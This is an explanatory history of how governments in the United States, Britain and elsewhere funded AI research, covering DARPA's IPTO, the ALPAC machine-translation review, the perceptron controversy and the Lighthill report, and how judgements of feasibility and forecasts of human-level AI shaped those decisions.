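# How government funding for AI responds to judgements of feasibility and forecasts of human-level AI

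## How governments pay for AI and ask whether it will work

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science concerned with machines that do things that require intelligence in people, such as understanding language, learning and solving problems. From the start, some AI researchers have aimed to build human-level AI, a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Since the 2010s, the usual name for this in policy documents has been artificial general intelligence (AGI).

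A private grant of $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the academics at the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College where AI took shape. The field's later growth depended largely on public money, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing. Officials who were seldom AI researchers therefore had to judge whether the work would succeed, and how soon.

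### Who decides, and how the money moves

In the United States, an agency proposes a budget for the coming year, and its parent department and the White House revise it and send it to Congress as part of the president's budget request. Committees that oversee the agency then draft an authorisation, a law that permits programmes and often sets ceilings or conditions for them. Other committees draft the appropriation, the law that provides the money. The amounts requested, authorised and appropriated often differ, so a large request or authorisation does not prove that anyone received that amount.

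For decades the largest public funder of AI was DARPA, the defence research agency founded in 1958 as ARPA and renamed in 1972. Its money comes through the annual defence appropriations act, and in fiscal year 2021 it had about $3.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). Congress can intervene in a single programme, as it did in 2003 when it restricted the use of funds for Total Information Awareness, a DARPA plan to search large databases for signs of terrorism. But about 100 programme managers, who typically serve for three to five years, make most of the choices about particular projects. They may consult outside reviewers but don't have to. They set milestones, which are results that a project must show by a given date, and they can end a project that misses them if the director of the technical office and the director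 of DARPA agree.

At the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of university science outside defence and medicine, managers must by contrast put proposals before panels of other scientists and choose mainly by the panels' rankings, according to the Congressional Research Service. An idea that few scientists support may have a better chance at DARPA, while research that produces good papers but no working device is more likely to keep its funding at the NSF.

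Two messages from August 1975, preserved in SAILDART (1975), an archive of files from Stanford University's AI laboratory, show part of the funding process from the applicant's side. Dave Russell, a DARPA official, told the laboratory's head, John McCarthy, that his proposal called for considerably more money than the agency had budgeted or had available. Two days later, Russell added that a final answer would have to wait for a budget review with the director.

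In Britain, the Treasury sets how much each department may spend, Parliament approves the money, and research councils divide the science share among applicants, advised by committees of scientists. The Science Research Council (SRC) did this for most university science in the 1970s. In Japan, the ministry responsible for industry ran the largest AI project of the 1980s. The European Union pays for research through multi-year programmes that member governments and the European Parliament must both approve.

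Advisory panels work alongside all of these bodies. They control no money, but a funder often commissions one when it wants to start, stop or defend a programme, and the panel's report can matter more than the budget papers. Two advisory reports come up throughout this history. One is by ALPAC, an American committee that reviewed machine translation in 1966, and the other is by the mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed AI for the SRC in 1973.

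### Three questions that officials merge

A panel or official who asks "will it work?" may be asking whether human-level AI is possible at all, when it will come, or whether current research is worth its cost.

A feasibility judgement is an official or commissioned opinion on whether a technical goal can be reached, either at all or with the methods and money available. These two kinds of judgement are easy to confuse, because a reviewer who thinks that a laboratory's method will fail can sound like one who thinks that the goal is impossible. A timeline forecast is a statement of when a capability will arrive, given as a date, a range or a probability.

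Suppose that a laboratory asks a science ministry for $10 million a year to keep developing a program that reads contracts. An adviser tells the minister that human-level AI is possible but will probably not arrive before 2070, and that each year's work on the program saves the courts $15 million. The minister will pay if she considers the savings, but not if she looks only at the date. Suppose instead that the adviser expects human-level AI by 2035, but the laboratory has made no progress for three years because its method fails on any document longer than a page. The case for this grant is now much weaker, even though the forecast is much more favourable to AI. The minister might do best to give the $10 million to a laboratory with a different method, or to spend it on preparing the courts for human-level AI.

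### A forecast at work: Licklider in 1960

*Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), was an early argument for public research on computers, and it separated the three questions unusually well. It proposed a close partnership in which people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work in between. Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's figures into comparable form.

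Licklider thought it entirely possible that machines would in due course outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he conceded the distant future to them rather than argue with enthusiasts. He took his date from a study group on the Air Force's future research needs, which had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do "much thinking or problem solving of military significance". This is a lower bar than human-level AI, since a machine could plan air raids well without being able to do other tasks. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 years to use it.

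Simple arithmetic shows why the argument was a good one. If the research takes D years and machines that can do the thinking alone arrive after T years, the partnership is useful for T − D years. With T at 20 and D at 5, that is 15 years, though Licklider added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. A sponsor could accept the conclusion without believing the machines would arrive in 1980. If they came later, the partnership would be useful for longer, and the investment would have been worthless only if they had arrived by about 1965. Few of the forecasts that later entered budget debates could be so wrong with so little consequence.

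The estimate was weaker evidence about AI than it looked, however. *J.C.R. Licklider's Vision for the IPTO* (Kita 2003) traces it through Licklider's papers. In November 1958 Licklider spoke for one of the committees in an Air Force study and said that such machines were 10 to 20 years away. An Air Force research office then paid for most of the work behind his 1960 paper. By 1961 AI, bionics and man-computer symbiosis were competing for the Air Force's attention, and Licklider presented symbiosis, his own line of research, as the most practical, though he also recommended money for AI. This doesn't make the 1980 figure dishonest, but it does mean that Licklider was seeking funding as well as forecasting, and that he was citing the Air Force's own study to the Air Force.

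### IPTO and its few large grants

Licklider soon had a budget of his own. His office, which would pay for most American AI, grew out of a sceptical judgement of feasibility. In June 1961 the Pentagon made DARPA responsible for improving command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. DARPA asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the government, for a study. Kita recounts that the study group took full automation as the ultimate goal but found that people commonly overrated what computers could do at the time, and that staff would have to remain the main processors of information. A later panel might have seen this shortfall as a reason to stop, but the group saw it as a reason to do basic research on pattern perception, learning and problem solving, among other things.

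That office was the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), which DARPA set up in 1962 with Licklider as its first director. By 1965 it was spending $15 million a year, far more on computing research than other agencies such as the Office of Naval Research, according to the National Research Council. It made large multi-year grants, mostly to groups rather than individuals, and did not send proposals to outside reviewers. Robert Taylor, its third director, recalled that a programme manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, the director of the office and the director of the agency.

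Kita counts nine organisations that IPTO funded in 1963. Four of them received money for AI: the Carnegie Institute of Technology, Stanford, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the System Development Corporation, a non-profit software contractor. MIT's Project MAC, the biggest of the early projects, worked mainly on time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. It received about $25 million between 1963 and 1970. The National Research Council found that roughly a third of its annual budget of $2.3 million went to AI, with few specific objectives attached.

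Historians differ on what Licklider promised in return. The National Research Council says he asserted in a 1964 paper that AI was a key to advanced command and control. Kita reads the same paper as making a more cautious claim, that AI researchers happened to be working on problems basic to command and control and that their tools "promise to be useful". The long passage Kita quotes supports the cautious reading.

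A director's view of the future also did not determine what the office funded. Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider in 1964, expected autonomous machines to one day replace the partnership between person and computer, but he still put new money into computer graphics, which serves that partnership.

Under these methods, long grants let laboratories assemble teams and buy machines that no single professor could have afforded, and doctoral students could count on support until they finished. But the methods also left the field with very few patrons. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh repeats a report that DARPA in the 1960s spent more on AI than the rest of the world put together, most of it at MIT and Stanford. He argues that the field was so exposed to the whims of government agencies because a handful of laboratories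 did most of the early work, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades they produced little with obvious commercial value that might have attracted other backers. If two or three officials changed their minds, researchers at the leading laboratories could think AI was collapsing, while those at a university that had never had DARPA money might notice almost no change.

### Where "AI winter" comes from

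An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in the field. The term goes back at least to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas, whose transcript McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*. Money was plentiful at the time. Roger Schank of Yale University said a DARPA representative had complained that the agency had more research money than researchers to take it.

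Drew McDermott, also of Yale, opened by describing a worst case five years ahead. In it, DARPA's new Strategic Computing programme for machine intelligence collapses, Japan's government gives up its own computer project, every start-up fails, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects because nobody will fund anything connected with AI. He said that "some" already called this the "AI Winter", a phrase that echoed "nuclear winter", the long cold that scientists then feared would follow a nuclear war. McDermott thought his scenario unlikely. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was even more confident, and told the audience that government funding is hard to start but tends to continue for a while once it has begun.

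The term "AI winter" began as a warning about the future, and writers later applied it to the past. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh accepts that a winter began in the late 1980s but rejects the earlier one that many accounts place between 1974 and 1980.

### The main cuts and expansions

The chronology below includes changes in spending rules as well as in the amounts spent. Its American figures for 1971 to 1996 come from the National Research Council.

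| Date | Direction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Expansion | US agencies begin substantial support for machine translation |
| 1962 | Expansion | DARPA sets up IPTO |
| 1966 | Cut | US money for machine translation dries up after the ALPAC report |
| 1969 | Restriction | Congress limits defence research to work with a direct military use |
| 1971 | Expansion | DARPA commits $3 million a year for five years to speech understanding |
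| 1973 | Cut | British support for AI shrinks around the time of the Lighthill report |
| Mid-1970s | Cut | DARPA moves money out of robotics and ends its speech programme without a second phase |
| 1982 | Expansion | Japan starts its Fifth Generation computer project |
| 1983 | Expansion | DARPA announces Strategic Computing, at $1 billion over ten years; Britain starts the Alvey programme |
| 1984–88 | Expansion | US federal spending on AI research rises from $106 million to $274 million a year |
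| Late 1980s | Cut | DARPA cuts AI within Strategic Computing |
| 1991–96 | Cut | DARPA's budget for basic information sciences, AI included, falls from $35 million to $22 million a year |
| 2018 | Expansion | DARPA announces more than $2 billion for new and existing AI programmes |
| 2021 | Expansion | A US law authorising a national AI research initiative takes effect |
| 2024 | Cut | Britain shelves £1.3 billion of planned spending on computing for research and AI |
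| 2025 | Mixed | The White House asks Congress to cut the NSF by more than half but to spare its AI research |
| 2026 | Cut averted | Congress keeps the NSF's budget close to its previous level |

Historians and participants have attributed these swings in funding to researchers' broken promises, reviews that gave governments a pretext for decisions they already wanted to make, changes in defence research policy, and fear of foreign rivals. Some deny that there was a general collapse in funding in the 1970s.

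## The view that broken promises caused the cuts

The most familiar explanation of the cuts is that AI researchers promised machines with human abilities within a few years and failed to deliver them. Sponsors funded the work because they believed the promises, and stopped when the machines did not appear. Daniel Crevier gave this explanation in a 1993 history that drew on researchers' recollections, and Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, extends it to the slump at the end of the 1980s.

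Researchers did make the promises in public. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music. They added that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 1960 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that the 1958 statements, while "magnificent", were "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell replied that they had a duty to alert leaders to developments they judged to be only a decade away.

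Garvey credits these forecasts with drawing DARPA's attention and money to AI. That link is doubtful because IPTO grew out of a sceptical study of command and control.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Crevier quotes, said researchers got caught up in "a web of increasing exaggeration". Their first proposals to DARPA promised too much, and the results fell well short. When they applied again, they felt unable to promise less than before, so they promised more. This can happen without anyone lying, if applicants fear that a modest proposal will look like an admission of failure. The gap between promise and result then widens with each renewal until the sponsor notices. According to Moravec, DARPA officials decided to teach "some of these people" a lesson and cut contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

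Moravec was a researcher recalling other people's motives, and some historians attribute the same DARPA cuts to a change in defence policy. Machine translation is a better test of whether broken promises caused cuts, because the forecasts, the spending and the sponsors' reasons are all documented.

### The 1954 demonstration and the money that followed

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructs how it worked. Leon Dostert, who had set up the interpreting system for the Nuremberg trials and now ran Georgetown's language institute, wanted a small working experiment instead of more theory. His colleague Paul Garvin supplied six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings.

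Each entry had numbered codes that determined which rule the machine applied. The Russian for "major general", for example, has the two words in the opposite order. When the machine reached the second word, a code made it check the first for a matching code, and if there was one, it printed the pair in reverse. Other codes selected between meanings. The stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the machine used the ending to choose. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, mostly about organic chemistry, and the machine printed readable English. But Garvin and Dostert had built the dictionary and the rules around those particular sentences, so the experiment gave little idea of how well the method would work on other texts.

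Dostert predicted that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well translate important subject areas in several languages. He thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. IBM's Cuthbert Hurd said the company would design a special translating machine, which should be ready in three to five years. Plumb (1954) wrote in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, on the front page of the New York Times, that there was no foreseeable limit to the number of words the device could store or languages it could translate. Dostert had been more careful than some of the reporters, warning that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other (Journal of the Franklin Institute, 1954).

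Before the demonstration, at a conference in 1952, Duncan Harkin of the Department of Defense told researchers that he expected his department, and probably other agencies, to fund projects. But Hutchins argues in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* (2005) that the demonstration was impressive enough to stimulate massive American funding. The Air Force's spending rose from $400,000 in 1956 to $1.5 million in 1959.

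ALPAC, the committee that later reviewed the field, put the total by 1965 at $19.8 million in *Language and Machines* (1966). The Department of Defense had provided $11.9 million, the NSF $6.6 million and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) $1.3 million directly. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers $12–13 million more realistic for translation research in the United States. The larger total includes a linguistics project at the University of Pennsylvania that few regarded as translation research, and Hutchins suspects that much of the Air Force's money paid for computer equipment.

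### Why the sponsors asked for a review

By the early 1960s, translation researchers had run into what Victor Yngve, who led the work at MIT, called a "semantic barrier". They could handle word order and word endings, but many sentences could be translated properly only by a machine that in some sense understood them. Nelson (1967), reporting on the review for *Science*, wrote that the sponsors had been growing more pessimistic for four or five years and had reduced their funding accordingly.

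The committee's list of grants only partly supports this. The table below shows the NSF's total grants by award date alongside the Air Force's spending by fiscal year.

| Year | Air Force ($ million) | NSF ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1.50 | 0.62 |
| 1960 | 1.40 | 0.41 |
| 1961 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 1962 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 1963 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 1964 | 2.05 | 1.51 |
| 1965 | 0.68 | 0.54 (to June) |

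The Air Force cut its spending by more than 60 per cent between 1959 and 1962, and Georgetown received nothing after 1963. But the NSF increased its funding over the same period, and the Air Force's spending jumped in 1964, when its own translation centre in Ohio became fully operational. So when the agencies called for a review, some had lost patience and others were still expanding their funding.

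The Department of Defense, the NSF and the CIA had set up a joint group to coordinate their programmes, and the group wanted independent technical advice. In October 1963 the director of the NSF asked the National Academy of Sciences, on behalf of all three, to form a committee. This committee, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its members included linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher. Two others, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and, Hutchins notes, had become disillusioned with it.

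### How ALPAC compared machines with translators

ALPAC began by setting out two grounds that could justify public support for research. The first was that the research was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission. The second was that it showed clear promise of cutting costs early, improving performance substantially or meeting an operational need. The agencies had funded translation research mostly in the hope of practical results, so the committee judged it mainly on the second ground.

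The committee therefore looked first at whether the government was short of translations, and concluded that there was no shortage. The Joint Publications Research Service, a federal bureau that sent work out to part-time specialists, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The whole government spent about $13 million a year on translation. The committee said it was puzzled that anyone would spend large sums on mechanising such a small and "already economically depressed industry".

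It then compared speed. Documents in the Air Force's machine system took 109 days on average, or 44 if urgent, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days. Most of the delay came from queues, production and post-editing (in which a person who knows both languages corrects the machine's output) rather than from the computer itself.

To measure quality, the psychologist John Carroll took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book, mixed up sentences from all six, and had 18 Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian rate each sentence on a nine-point scale of intelligibility. The human translations averaged 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. A score of 5 meant that a reader could get the general idea, but only after considerable study. A separate study for the Air Force found that readers' comprehension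 of physics papers was 29 per cent lower with unedited machine output than with a human translation, and 13 per cent lower with post-edited machine output.

The cost of machine translation depended on whether anyone corrected it. With post-editing, the Air Force paid about $36 per 1,000 Russian words. Its own translators cost $40, but outside contractors cost $33 and the Joint Publications Research Service about $22. Unedited output cost less than $8, but it took longer to read, and ALPAC put a price on the readers' time:

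S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

S is the saving from using the machine for 1,000 words. C_H and C_M are the costs of the human and machine translations, W is a reader's hourly pay, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours each reader needs for the machine and human versions. The committee used $21.60 for the human translation, $7.63 for the machine's, pay of $10 an hour, and reading times of 0.16 hours for the machine version and 0.08 for the human one. The saving is $13.97 minus 80 cents for every reader, so the machine saves $13.17 with one reader and loses money with 18 or more. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most of its translations, which by this calculation made machine output very expensive.

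This last step is weak because it assumes that someone reads every copy in full. Elsewhere in the report, the committee worried about translations that nobody read. Under the committee's own formula, machine translation was the better choice for a paper that three specialists wanted quickly.

### The verdict, and whether it was about feasibility or cost

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It defined machine translation strictly, as a process with no human editing. It did not call the goal impossible. The members thought a sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out, and they quoted Yngve's conviction that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. They also thought it wise to "press forward undaunted, in the name of science". But they rejected the idea that better practical translation was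 a good enough reason to pay for the work.

They recommended money for two other things. The first was computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, which they wanted the government to support as a science without asking for early practical results. Some scientists at the Academy feared that the report might harm this research as well as machine translation, so Pierce added a statement in which he suggested $2.5–3 million a year for four or five centres. That was more than the agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year. The second was practical help for human translators, such as better reference works, quicker production and computer-made glossaries that list a text's technical terms in order with their translations. The West German armed forces had tested such glossaries. Translators took 66 per cent longer on average without one and made a third fewer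 errors with one.

The committee based its verdict on both feasibility and cost, and it is not clear that either would have been enough alone. If cheap and accurate machine translation had been close, it would have passed the committee's practical test even with plenty of translators available, because it would have saved money. If translators had been scarce, the verdict might have been different despite the poor prospects, since the members wrote that their attitude "might be different" if they had found a pressing need. Broken promises account for the committee's judgement of feasibility. Dostert's five years had passed twice over, and the committee pointedly printed some of the neat sentences of 1954 after four samples of recent machine output that were much harder to read. But broken promises don't account for the committee's finding that the government already had enough translators,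 which would have been just as true if Dostert had promised nothing.

### Objections to ALPAC, and its defence

Hutchins's main objection is that the review was too narrow. The committee considered only what American agencies needed, which was mostly English translations of Russian scientific writing, and ignored the needs of commerce and industry in an expanding world economy. Hutchins argues that this encouraged an insularity that set American research back while work continued in Europe and Japan.

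He also finds the comparison with the 1954 system unfair. That system translated only sentences chosen for it, whereas the four later systems were given an unprepared article on space biology, and two of them were still experimental. The committee was also selective about post-editing. In its own trial, eight translators found post-editing harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six noticed little difference, but in the main text the committee dwelt on a physicist who had found the work miserable.

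Some users were happier with machine translation than a reader of the report might expect. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which used Georgetown's system, 16 to 20 scientists had regularly read unedited machine translations over two years. An official there told Nelson that the scientists were satisfied, although nobody was "raving about the grammatical beauty". The machine was no cheaper than a human translator, but at Oak Ridge it was much faster. The committee's case has a real gap here, because the committee measured speed mainly on the Air Force's post-edited documents, where editing and production caused most of the delay.

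The charge of narrowness is better directed at the committee's remit than at the committee. Three agencies had asked for advice on their own spending, so it was reasonable to focus on their needs. Hutchins himself accepts that the quality of machine translation was poor, that it did not seem to justify the money, and that the committee was right to call for translators' aids and basic research. The report was less reliable as a guide to the long term, since the Air Force installed a new translation system, Systran, as early as 1970.

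### How far and how fast the money fell

Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and persuaded the public that machine translation was hopeless, though the committee had not gone nearly that far. The decline was less sudden than this implies. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had closed in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Wayne State University carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The committee's figures stop in 1965, so these closing dates are a better guide to the later decline than any annual total. They suggest that the field was already shrinking in places when the report came out, and that starting new projects was very hard afterwards.

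The committee wanted to protect basic research, but it presented the case for that research less prominently than its doubts about machine translation. Pierce's figure for computational linguistics appeared in a covering letter. The sentence about machine translation having no predictable prospect was short, quotable and in the body of the report, so an official looking for a reason to close a translation project could find it quickly.

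R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, admitted to Nelson that exaggerated claims had turned many people against machine translation. In the same interview he predicted that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four to five years, perhaps sooner. Dostert had forecast about the same wait thirteen years earlier. This resembles the habit that Moravec described at DARPA, and Macdonald was himself affected by the cuts.

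Machine translation is therefore good evidence that a field can lose funding when forecasts are not met, but weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. Dostert had promised a useful product in a single line of work, and officials could check that promise by reading the translations and looking at what they cost. In 1966, sponsors had no comparable way to check Simon's forecast for 1980.

### The perceptron

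The perceptron, an early neural network, was another line of research that lost its standing in the 1960s. Frank Rosenblatt developed it in a university laboratory with money from the US Navy. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron*, a chapter of an online history, dates the Navy's support to July 1957. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. When it gets an example wrong, a learning rule adjusts the weights. The perceptron was a rival to symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. Simon, Newell and MIT's Marvin Minsky took the symbolic approach.

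In the standard account, work on the perceptron ended because of *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book in which Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert proved that such machines cannot do certain things. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the right answer is "yes" if exactly one of two inputs is on and "no" otherwise. If a perceptron has weights a and b and threshold t, its total is 0 when both inputs are off. The answer must then be "no", so t is at least 0. With only one input on, the answer must be "yes", so a and b are each greater than t. Their sum is then greater than 2t, and so greater than t, and the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on. No choice of weights can avoid this error. A network with a further layer of adjustable units can solve the problem, but researchers in the 1960s had no good general method for training one.

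The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, in a 1996 article in Social Studies of Science, disputes that the proofs by themselves ended the research. Researchers could interpret them as limits on a simple machine or as a verdict on neural networks in general. He argues that the harsher reading became official because symbolic AI was by then an established field, with its own authorities and system for distributing resources. Papert was also unhappy with the standard account. In *One AI or Many?*, on the Daily Papert site, he called it "a romantic story" in which he had been given a role, though he granted that he was not a neutral observer.

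The pattern of funding gives Olazaran some support. Communications of the ACM reports that the Air Force and the Navy also funded the early work of Minsky, the perceptron's leading critic, so he shared some military sponsors with Rosenblatt, its inventor. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* reports that Marvin Denicoff, who was responsible for information sciences at the Office of Naval Research, later remarked that DARPA's backing of symbolic AI was much larger than the Navy's support for Rosenblatt. A book published in 1969 also cannot explain any loss of money earlier in the decade, although its arguments may have circulated before then.

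Olazaran's conclusion calls for caution, however. His doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran 1991), starts from the principle that technical superiority results from winning a scientific controversy and so cannot explain the win. Anyone who starts from that principle will find a social explanation. But the difficulty of training networks with several layers was a real obstacle, and a method for training them was central to the revival of neural networks in the 1980s. A sponsor in the late 1960s could have doubted Rosenblatt's approach on its merits.

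Neither version treats broken promises as the main cause, and the comparison with symbolic AI is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The symbolic researchers Simon and Newell had made bolder forecasts than most, including that a computer would be chess champion by 1968. No computer beat the reigning human champion in a match until 1997. Yet DARPA supported the symbolic laboratories generously throughout the 1960s, while the perceptron fell out of favour.

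## The view that the Lighthill report served a decision already wanted

Olazaran's account of the perceptron suggests that people who distribute research money may adopt a technical verdict because it suits them, and some historians make a similar claim about governments. In their view, an official who already wants to refuse or end a grant, because it costs too much or the laboratory is badly run, commissions a feasibility judgement and then cites it as the reason. Nobody has to lie, because the official can choose a reviewer whose opinions are already known or tell him what the worry is. The official has more or less decided before the review begins, whereas officials who make cuts because of broken promises lose confidence in the research first and then decide to stop paying.

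The best-documented candidate for a report that served a decision already wanted is James Lighthill's survey of AI for the Science Research Council (SRC), dated July 1972. The SRC published it early in 1973 with comments by four other scientists, and the collection is now online as *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues 1973).

### Michie's laboratory and the American computer

Donald Michie, who had worked at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, founded Britain's longest-established AI group at the University of Edinburgh. According to Tate (2022), in *AI & Robotics @ Edinburgh*, the group began in 1963 as the Experimental Programming Unit. It became the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966, with the help of a large SRC grant. A year later the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins moved there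 from Cambridge.

The newcomers' aims differed somewhat from Michie's. Longuet-Higgins saw computers as a tool for studying the brain. Michie liked large team projects with possible industrial uses, and had helped to start a university company that sold software for the department's programming language. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a history of the Lighthill report, quotes a 1982 study in which James Fleck called this style "rather swashbuckling". Fleck added that other departments, which had heavy teaching loads, resented a group that did so much research and attracted so much publicity.

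Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, describes how the department broke up. Gregory had chaired it and done most of the routine administration. When he left for Bristol in 1970, his colleagues, who were already competing for computer time, disagreed about who should take over this work. The university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department.

Edinburgh also wanted a new computer, the PDP-10, made in the United States by the Digital Equipment Corporation. Sussex, the other main centre of British AI, was pushing for American hardware too. Michie argued for the PDP-10 mainly because the big American laboratories used it, so a British group that had one could run those laboratories' programs and programming languages without rewriting them. He admitted that depending on an import was embarrassing. He proposed that Britain develop AI software for its own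 computers, with a full project running by about 1977, but said that even this work would need a PDP-10 from the start.

### Flowers chooses a reviewer

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, the chairman of the SRC, asked Lighthill to assess AI, "its achievements, its practitioners, its promise and its needs" (Harper and Powell, 2009, *Catalogue of the papers and correspondence of Sir (Michael) James Lighthill*). Flowers was therefore asking for his opinion of the researchers as well as the subject.

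Lighthill held a chair at Cambridge and was an authority on the flow of air and water, but had never worked on AI. He had earlier run the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, which had 8,000 staff. In 1966 he sat on a panel that examined Britain's fusion research, and he wrote a minority report with another member, Frank Jones.

The SRC said it wanted an outsider because it was receiving more and more applications for AI research from several disciplines and already had plenty of advice from specialists. Lighthill described his report as a lay person's view of AI after two months of reading and conversation. Agar found the bill in Lighthill's papers, for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day, or £491.40.

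### Why Lighthill endorsed two kinds of AI research and not the third

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by purpose. A stood for advanced automation, in which machines replace people at particular tasks such as reading print or assembling products. C stood for computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers test models of the brain, or of abilities such as memory and language, against experiments. B stood for both "building robots" and the "bridge" between A and C. By a robot he meant any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that play chess or solve puzzles.

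Lighthill argued that automation and brain research each had a clear aim and neighbouring fields that could judge the results. Control engineers could say whether a machine was worth having, and psychologists and neurobiologists could say whether a model fitted the data. He thought robot-building had no such aim and deserved money only if it supplied ideas to the other two. If it did not, AI was not really one subject, and a research council had no reason to treat it as one.

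Lighthill's praise for the work he endorsed was lukewarm. He said automation had to compete with ordinary engineering, which had already produced an aircraft landing system that the authorities were satisfied would fail less than once in ten million landings. He cited ALPAC's review on machine translation, and said that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". The programs that did well contained much knowledge about one narrow field. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the possible structures of a molecule from measurements of its fragments.

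Lighthill was much harder on robot-building. Machines with a camera and a hand needed large amounts of computer time just to tell simple objects apart. After 25 years of effort, the best chess programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club. Scientists he respected had written to him in 1972 that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill compared these forecasts with the record of earlier ones and concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". He reported that people who had studied the work commonly believed such systems would not arrive in the twentieth century, and he refused to speculate about anything later. His judgement of feasibility was therefore limited to the twentieth century, and he did not say that human-level AI was impossible.

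Lighthill gave a separate postscript to the work most likely to change a reader's mind. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, had written a program that answered questions and obeyed commands in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it greatly, but he noted that a large computer could only just hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected the method to fail on anything much larger.

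### The combinatorial explosion

His reason was the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Suppose that a program has to find a series of actions that leads to a goal. If it has n actions to choose from at each step, and the goal is r steps away, the number of sequences it may have to check is

N = nʳ

The table below illustrates this for 10 possible actions and a computer that checks a million sequences a second, a generous assumption for 1972.

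| Steps to the goal | Sequences | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 15 | 1,000 trillion | 32 years |

Faster hardware helps little. If a program has 10 possible actions at each step, a computer a thousand times as fast can look only three steps further in the same time. Extra knowledge can even make the search harder if it gives the program more actions to consider. With 20 actions instead of 10, there are nearly 33,000 times as many 15-step sequences.

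AI researchers dealt with this by using heuristics, rules of thumb that discard unpromising options. If a heuristic leaves only three of the ten actions at each step, there are about 14 million sequences of 15 steps, which the computer can check in 14 seconds. But the heuristic may also discard the right answer. Lighthill agreed that heuristics worked but pointed out that people supplied them. In chess, a programmer wrote the formula that scored each position, and the machine applied it quickly and reliably. Lighthill therefore credited the success of these programs to human intelligence and saw no sign in it that a machine could handle a wide range of problems on its own.

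The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to programs that search blindly. It does not show whether a program could learn good heuristics of its own, as a general-purpose machine would need to do. Lighthill was pessimistic about this because results up to 1972 had been disappointing. Those results were reasonable evidence about the methods of the time, but much weaker evidence about methods nobody had tried.

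### The comments printed with the report

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote the longest reply. He argued that B should stand for basic research into the general principles of intelligent behaviour, in machines or animals, and that this research had produced most of the ideas and programming languages used in the rest of AI. Robots also had a scientific purpose, he argued, because a machine that has to deal with the real world exposes problems that a programmer would otherwise solve without noticing. For example, researchers had learned how messy visual images are only when they tried to make machines interpret them. Lighthill had speculated, half seriously, that men built robots to make up for being unable to bear children. Sutherland replied that a scientist's unconscious motives have no bearing on the value of the work.

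He said that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that nobody could yet tell how far heuristics would overcome it. He admitted that no solution was in sight for making a program create its own heuristics.

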